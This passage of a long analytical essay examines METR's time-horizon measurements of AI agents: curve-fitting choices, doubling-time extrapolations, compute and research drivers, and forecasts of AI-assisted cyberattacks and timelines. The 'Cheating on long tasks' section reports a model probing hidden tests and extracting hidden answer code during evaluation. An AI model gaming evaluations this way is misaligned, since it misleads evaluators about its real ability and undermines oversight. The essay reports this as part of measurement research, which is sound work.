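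An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Kwa argues that even this would matter little to the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Such errors could affect the recent trend more. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no recorded times, so a consistent bias in the experts' guesses could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, which can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

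### The shape of the curve

The S-shaped, or logistic, curve is also a modeling choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and describes the curve as a convenient form that isn't based on an account of how reasoning breaks down. An alternative curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need, ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

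The choice matters more for models near the top of the suite, because easy tasks affect the fit in an odd way. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower along its whole length, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

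Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To choose between the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results that were left out. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. The published figures used a separate slope for each model.

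Nguyen and Fithian started with the shared slope and questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can rise steeply or stay nearly flat but can't go down, and fitted its shape to results from 26 models.

The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. This means a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. In tests on task families not used in the fit, the spline's average predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came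 from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

The flat stretch may help explain why the estimates for GPT-4 fell so far when METR changed its tasks. If tasks of 3 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard, a small change in the success rate shifts the estimated horizon a lot.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their reanalysis does not change it. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. METR's published horizons match those scores, once rescaled, almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures human time.

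This matters for longer tasks because nobody knows whether the straight line continues above 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch, for example between one week and one month of work, a modest improvement in models could raise horizons from a week to a month. In a steep stretch, horizons would grow more slowly even if models kept improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect new, longer tasks to follow the old relation, and the usual method of fitting the curve would not reveal a bend.

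### Cheating on long tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that was designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

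The horizon depended on how the evaluators scored those runs. 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives horizons of 11.3 hours and 270 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 11,400 hours. The shorter horizon must come from the stricter treatment of cheating. The two differ by a factor of 24, or about four and a half doublings, so the scoring decision changed the estimate by as much as about 16 months of progress would at the latest doubling time.

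Every way of scoring a run in which the model cheated can distort the results. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure ignores the possibility that the model could have done the task honestly but found the shortcut first. Leaving the run out avoids both errors but shrinks an already small set of long tasks, and the tasks where a model cheats may well be the hardest ones for it. Long tasks probably make these problems worse, since an agent that works through hundreds of steps has more chances to come across a weakness in the test.

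METR notes that how often a model cheats also depends partly on the prompts in the scaffold. The evaluators worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what they published.

Some of the cheating helps forecast attack skill, because an agent that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has done a small part of what an attacker does, even though it has failed at the programming task.

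### Self-contained tasks and real work

Even a perfect measurement on these tasks would not show how well the result applies to other work. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but people's work is rarely like that. People rely on earlier conversations and on knowing the code, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

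Developers also train models on tasks with automatic checks, so a test built from similar tasks can overstate the models' ability. To avoid this while keeping the test gradable, an evaluator has to write more realistic tasks than those used in training, which Kwa considers hard.

Horizons differ widely between fields. For mathematics they were similar to those for software, but for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A 50% horizon means very little in fields where the time a task takes people is only weakly linked to whether models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found such a weak link in video-understanding tasks.

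The most awkward exception is SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark built from freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work in it, so models ought to fail more often on expensive jobs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and success. Kwa writes, "I still don't know why this is." Prices may be a poor guide to hours, since a client might pay extra for an urgent or tedious job. If they are a good guide, length predicts success on METR's tasks but not on this sample of paid work, which would be a serious problem for forecasts measured in hours.

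There is also evidence that horizons understate what agents can do. Cotra notes that agents have built a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Those jobs would take a person weeks or months, far beyond the agents' measured horizons at the time. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected. Both jobs were very well specified, which is the kind of work agents do best.

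The gap is in the other direction for everyday work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the estimated horizons of OpenAI and Google models with figures the two companies had published about their own use of agents running the same models. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

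These ratios are shaky because the long horizons come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours, not from METR measurements, and they are well past the range that METR considered reliable. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses in an addendum. But a large gap is plausible. When METR had software maintainers judge patches in place of automatic tests, one model's 50% horizon shrank by a factor of six, and messier work at a stricter success rate could easily shrink it by more.

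Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. As with the maintainers' reviews, a widening gap would matter more to a forecast than a large but constant one. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, especially since staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

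For jobs that last months, it is also unclear which hours should count towards a task's length. METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A task counts as long only if its later steps depend on what happened in earlier ones. Searching a thousand programs for flaws may take months of labour without being a long task, whereas working through a single defended network could be one.

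People also rarely spend months on a project alone, since they ask colleagues for help and get corrections from a manager. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets normal feedback over three years, or would have to manage the whole project without feedback. None of METR's tasks involved interacting with a person, so Kwa concludes that the question has no right answer.

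## Why a ten-year extrapolation is so uncertain

If the time horizon doubles every D months, ten years of growth multiply it by

2^(120/D)

because ten years contain 120/D doublings. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives 33 doublings, or growth of about 10 billion-fold. The seven months that METR found for the years since 2019 give 17 doublings, or about 145,000-fold. Both doubling times come from METR's own measurements, yet the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 75,000.

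Both forecasts imply tasks that would take one person far longer than a career. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a 40-hour working week. Multiplying that by 145,000 gives almost 3,000 years of full-time work for one person, and multiplying it by 10 billion gives about 200 million years.

The date of a nearby milestone is much less sensitive to the doubling time, D. Growing by a factor of M takes D × log₂(M) months, so an error in D changes the wait only in proportion. METR's naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours in July 2027. A general software task of 1,000 hours, about six working months, is five times as long, so reaching it would take another 2.3 doublings.

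| Doubling time after July 2027 | Growth over ten years at that rate | 50% horizon reaches 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 10 billion-fold | spring 2028 |
| 5 months | 17 million-fold | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 145,000-fold | late 2028 |
| 12 months | 1,000-fold | late 2029 |

These dates show how sensitive the calculation is; they aren't predictions. They concern software tasks in general, not attacks, and assume that the fast pace lasts until July 2027. If the doubling time rose to seven months straight away, a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would grow to 1,000 hours in the summer of 2029.

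The required success rate matters about as much as the doubling time over this range. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, an 80% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task would take 3.3 more doublings than a 50% chance would. That adds a year at the fastest rate in the table and nearly two years at a doubling time of seven months. Over a decade, the growth rate matters far more than either choice, and whether that rate lasts depends on what has been causing the growth.

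### Computing power and the money behind it

Each year, developers have tripled or quadrupled the computing power used to train their largest models, and time horizons have grown about as fast. Ten more years at that rate would make training runs 59,000 to a million times as large as today's.

AI companies pay for part of this growth with revenue, and use that revenue to persuade investors to pay for the rest. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in the first part of 2026. Much of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd considers it an open question whether Anthropic can keep up that pace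 once it earns most of the revenue.

AI revenue can't grow even 3.2-fold a year for ten years. Starting from $100 billion a year (a round figure for illustration), it would exceed the world's economic output within seven years. A ten-year forecast therefore has to include a slowdown in revenue growth. Investors could bring the slowdown forward by losing confidence, or delay its effect by lending against expected profits.

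Energy imposes a similar limit. The first campuses drawing about a gigawatt for a single AI company were due for completion in 2026. If the largest project's power use doubled every year from that level, it would reach about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, and companies can spread training over several sites. But chip factories and power lines take years to build, so a shortage of either could last through many doublings at the recent rate.

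Even if computing power were limited, each dollar would still buy more AI performance over time. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That is faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. The five benchmarks behind the estimate cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the price of long programming jobs may have fallen at a different rate.

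An unusually large training run can also make recent growth look more durable than it is. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers this as a possible reason why Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. It guesses that training the model took about 10²⁷ calculations, which would be normal for the industry but might be high for Anthropic. If so, Anthropic took several steps of growth at once, and its later models would improve more slowly until its computing power returned to trend.

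### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to get more from the same computing power. Anthropic has called these innovations compute multipliers. A change that halves the computing power needed for a given ability has a multiplier of two. Effective compute is the computing power actually used, multiplied by all the multipliers.

Progress in algorithms depends partly on the supply of chips, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and some ideas pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ calculations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A researcher who measured progress only at the larger size would credit the whole factor of 4 to the algorithm, although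 most of the gain depended on growth in computing power.

If computing power stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow too. Davidson expects this effect to be small, guessing that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months and that the size of training runs changes little in that time. Davidson also asks companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. More generally, researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the same percentage gain tends to take more work each time.

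### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Progress also sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. A change in the mix of benchmarks could account for some of the acceleration.

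Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may be impossible to repeat. A developer that uses 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training can increase that share a hundredfold while only doubling the total computing power it uses. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. If this explains the fast doubling since 2024, that pace is temporary, and the doubling time will return to roughly the earlier seven months.

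A slowdown in 2026 was reasonable to expect, but METR's November update doesn't show one. Either reinforcement learning still has room to grow, or its contribution slowed and something else made up the difference.

Outside pre-training, models improve through reinforcement learning, better data in later training, and more computing power per answer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the combined effect by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Among models matched this way, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a complete halt in pre-training progress would cut the overall pace roughly in half. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if every developer had to rely on later training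 at once.

### Training material for very long tasks

Reinforcement learning becomes slower as tasks get longer. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, one attempt at a 1,000-hour task takes it 100 hours. Twenty successive rounds of attempting the task and adjusting the model would take almost three months, even if the developer ran thousands of copies at once. Each attempt might produce only a pass or fail, with no indication of which of many thousands of actions caused the result.

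Developers can get around this by scoring intermediate stages, but someone has to decide what counts as a good one, and each stage is another opportunity for reward hacking. They can also train on shorter tasks and rely on the skills carrying over, which some evidence suggests they do. Besides the browser and compiler mentioned earlier, Cotra cites agents that adapted a giant game to run on a different system. But these projects were unusually well specified, and the game even had a working original to compare against. An agent that has to choose its own intermediate goals has much less guidance.

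### AI that speeds up AI research

Coding agents could change the growth rate by doing part of the research behind the next model. If better models speed up this research, even better models arrive sooner, and the doubling time shrinks as the horizon grows.

The amount of code that agents write is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. They think at least some speed-up is plausible, but expect that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI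 into real workplaces could dampen it.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

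METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration came from an error in the starting point.

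Readers can't check most of the case made in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

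A ten-year extrapolation depends heavily on scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. When internal models are included, the jump becomes part of a trend. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

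Doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment.

1. Progress comes from growth in both computing power and compute multipliers. If computing power normally supplies between a third and a half of the growth and doesn't speed up, the multipliers have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
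2. Finding multipliers takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor. An increase of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labor.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, researchers need still more help just to keep the same pace, so Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is a factor of 10.

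Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the calculated figure. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labor counts for half of the result. If it counted for a third, the calculation would require 8 to 27 times the labor even before the third step. Needing 27 times the labor would be a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling at all.

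The pace of AI progress depends on whether the help from better models grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, each improvement shortens the wait for the next one, and Cotra's naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. If it doesn't, AI speeds up research temporarily and the pace then settles. One year of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish these cases, particularly when most of the evidence is secret.

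According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

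Both companies' figures could be right. Anthropic may use its models more heavily in research, or have research problems that suit them better. The two companies also use different indexes, and neither has published enough to put both on one scale. METR's trend follows the best available model, so a speedup at just one company would be enough to raise the forecast.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

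In November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It doesn't saturate like a coding benchmark, and there is no task for a model to cheat on.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

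A measurement problem could have produced some of the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI says the sample is small.

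Even if the bend is real, it may be a poor guide to the future. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had saved up. The bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. From 2022 to late 2026, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. Models due in 2027 will test this, because progress should slow if OpenAI was only catching up.

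Capability indexes haven't shown the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note suggesting that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR presents this as a hypothesis and gave the note less review than its usual reports. For now, we can't convert a sevenfold change in loss into a sevenfold change in anything an attacker or programmer would notice.

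Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so it would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

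### Three curves through the same points

A simple model of failure shows how the horizon could follow very different paths. Suppose an agent makes a mistake it can't recover from once every N hours of human-equivalent work, on average. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then e^(−t/N), and its 50% horizon is 0.69 × N. A 40-hour horizon corresponds to one such mistake every 58 hours, and a 1,000-hour horizon to one every 1,440 hours.

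If developers halve the rate of fatal mistakes at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, which appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the one before. This could happen because AI helps with research, or because an agent that can reliably notice and repair its own errors may find a two-month task little harder than a one-month task. Thomas Kwa of METR accepts a more general argument for faster-than-exponential growth: an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity, though this doesn't establish when growth would speed up.

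Growth flattens if developers can't make one kind of fatal mistake less frequent. For example, if an agent loses track of a project's purpose once every 1,000 hours, and nothing developers try reduces that rate, its horizon can never pass 690 hours, however much it improves at everything else. Shortages of chips, money or training tasks would also flatten the curve, by slowing improvement.

These paths are almost identical at first. If the ceiling is 690 hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon is at only 6% of it, and its horizon would be doubling every 3.8 months instead of every 3.6. No existing test could detect that difference. The slowdown would become obvious only at horizons of a few hundred hours, which are about a year away at the current pace.

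An upward bend is nearly as hard to see. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After 15 months, the horizon would be 1.9 times as long as on the exponential path, but the uncertainty around a single model's horizon can be much larger than that difference. The doubling times add up to 36 months, so this curve reaches infinity in December 2029. Today's data can't rule out either this curve or the one that never reaches 1,000 hours.

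Epoch AI had the same difficulty with real data, because several accelerating curves predicted later results nearly as well as its best fit. Forecasting models therefore depend on assumptions that the data barely constrain. The AI Futures model, which simulates how AI progress could speed up further AI progress, has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the previous one. Kwa notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could take over a leading developer's programming work, from 2028 to 2050.

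### What a horizon of years would measure

Even if the curve stayed exponential, its later values might not mean much. David Rein, one of the researchers behind METR's method, says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the horizon is meant to exclude expertise. Models can solve olympiad problems that almost no one can, yet fail at tasks such as booking a flight. Rein wants to measure what those tasks require, which is something like carrying out a long series of actions.

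Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that this groups together tasks of very different difficulty. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same time for people who know how. Rein said that the answer to this objection was speculative.

METR can measure how long a task of a few hours takes people by hiring those who already have the relevant skills. But on a three-year project, people acquire much of the expertise along the way. They also change the goal when early results disappoint, so two capable teams given the same instructions may end up doing different work. The number of hours then depends more on how a particular team's work unfolded than on the task itself.

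Timing people on multi-year tasks would be impractical in any case. A team that started a three-year task today would finish in December 2029, and by then the models being evaluated would be long out of date. People also now use AI at work, so an evaluator would have to forbid it for three years or accept a human completion time that shrinks as models improve.

A forecast of months-long attacks needs only the part of the ten-year curve between a working week and perhaps several thousand hours, where the units still have some meaning. If the recent pace holds, models will pass through that range in the next two or three years. The main question for the rest of the decade is then how cheap and widespread the ability becomes.

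### Policy and shocks

All these curves assume that developers keep building as fast as they can, but two leading companies have discussed ways to slow down. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, a company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

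A limit on loss alone would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov estimates that it could at most halve the pace, because models would still improve through later training. According to Lorica, Anthropic raises a related concern that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. When the limit rose, they might advance faster than before. The trend could therefore flatten and then jump, which no smooth curve would predict.

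A war or trade dispute that cut off advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan, could interrupt progress with no warning in the data, as could a financial crash that ended the borrowing that pays for new data centers. A two-year standstill would leave the horizon about 100 times shorter than it would otherwise be at the fastest doubling rate, but only 11 times shorter at a doubling time of seven months. At either rate, the standstill would delay the 1,000-hour horizon by two years, which is three times the delay if the doubling time slowed from 3.6 to seven months in July 2027.

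## How earlier forecasts fared and what forecasters expect now

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, so forecasts of coding ability measured in hours go back only 21 months. That is long enough to score a few of them.

### Forecasts of coding ability

METR made the first forecast when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. It extrapolated that the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, but GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours. A month is now two doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in mid-2027 at the most recent pace, and in early 2028 even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months.

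The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April of that year. They expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score in August was about 75%. Models later passed 85%, though memorized answers probably helped. Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, later estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions during 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as forecast. The scenario's bigger prediction, that AI would outdo the best human programmers in March 2027, can't be tested yet.

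Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, first overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalled seeing good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without a big jump in performance, and GPT-5 didn't seem to be built on a much better pre-trained model. Greenblatt therefore lowered the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

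Greenblatt also expected the horizon to double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's two hours to about 15 by November 2026. Part of the gap between 15 and 40 hours exists because METR changed its tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon. Starting from the higher figure gives about 23 hours, still too low. Even at Greenblatt's slower rate, one more doubling would bring the horizon to two weeks in the spring of 2027.

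On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. By 5 March, she considered the forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had come out in February with a measured horizon of about 12 hours and ten months of progress remained. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if a horizon that long could be measured.

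November's 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and far below her revised one. The comparison is rough, since METR used new tasks in November, and a newer model may yet score higher. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months. Cotra had warned that she didn't take the 12 hours literally, and it was probably an overestimate. Her January forecast was too low, but her revision seems to have been too high.

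### Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecasts in words that stand for ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. Its first assessment of AI, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. The next, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared in May 2025.

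Much of the evidence for scoring the second assessment is recent. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had still observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

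| Judgement in May 2025, for the period to 2027 | Probability word | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | almost certain | Under way, according to the NCSC |
| AI mainly improves existing methods of attack and doesn't create new kinds | highly likely | Correct so far: the NCSC says none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks are new |
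| More states and other groups gain access to AI tools for intrusion | highly likely | Correct: criminals and state-sponsored groups both use them |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defenses lag | realistic possibility | Hard to score without a measure of vulnerability |
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | unlikely | Open: models have done this on a simulated network with no defenders |

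This is a good record, but the NCSC gave its highest probabilities to fairly safe predictions. It is also judging its own forecast when it reports a rise in attacks, and the announcement gave no figure for the rise.

The last judgement is the most informative because it was the NCSC's only prediction about full autonomy and later evidence weighs against it. In May 2025 the agency thought skilled attackers would have to stay involved, and that only highly capable states could soon use AI's full potential in advanced operations. On 1 December 2026, after AISI's latest test, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks. It cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, but told organizations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. KBY Technologies'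 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027.

The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028, in a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), and in its annual review. In the review, it considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on critical national infrastructure (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). The NCSC also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals.

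In June the NCSC's assessment for 2028 had used the weaker word "likely", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. But that forecast was about attackers using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The November forecast requires only a single ransomware attack, so its stronger wording doesn't show that the NCSC had become more worried since June.

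Neither of the review's predictions requires an autonomous agent. A gang that used AI to write its malware and did the rest by hand might fulfil the first. The review expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing tactics than to find new flaws, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). This prediction concerns attackers' behaviour rather than AI's abilities, since AI had helped find two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of websites shortly before the review came out.

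### What forecasters expect now

Most current forecasts are about automating research or work in general, and nearly every forecaster uses a different milestone. Kokotajlo uses the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines by whether a company would choose its AI over its programmers. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives the date that Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland forecasts for the same milestone.

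Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate that Digg reported in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a forecast that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave another in a debate Patel hosted. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June.

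| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | median mid-2028 |
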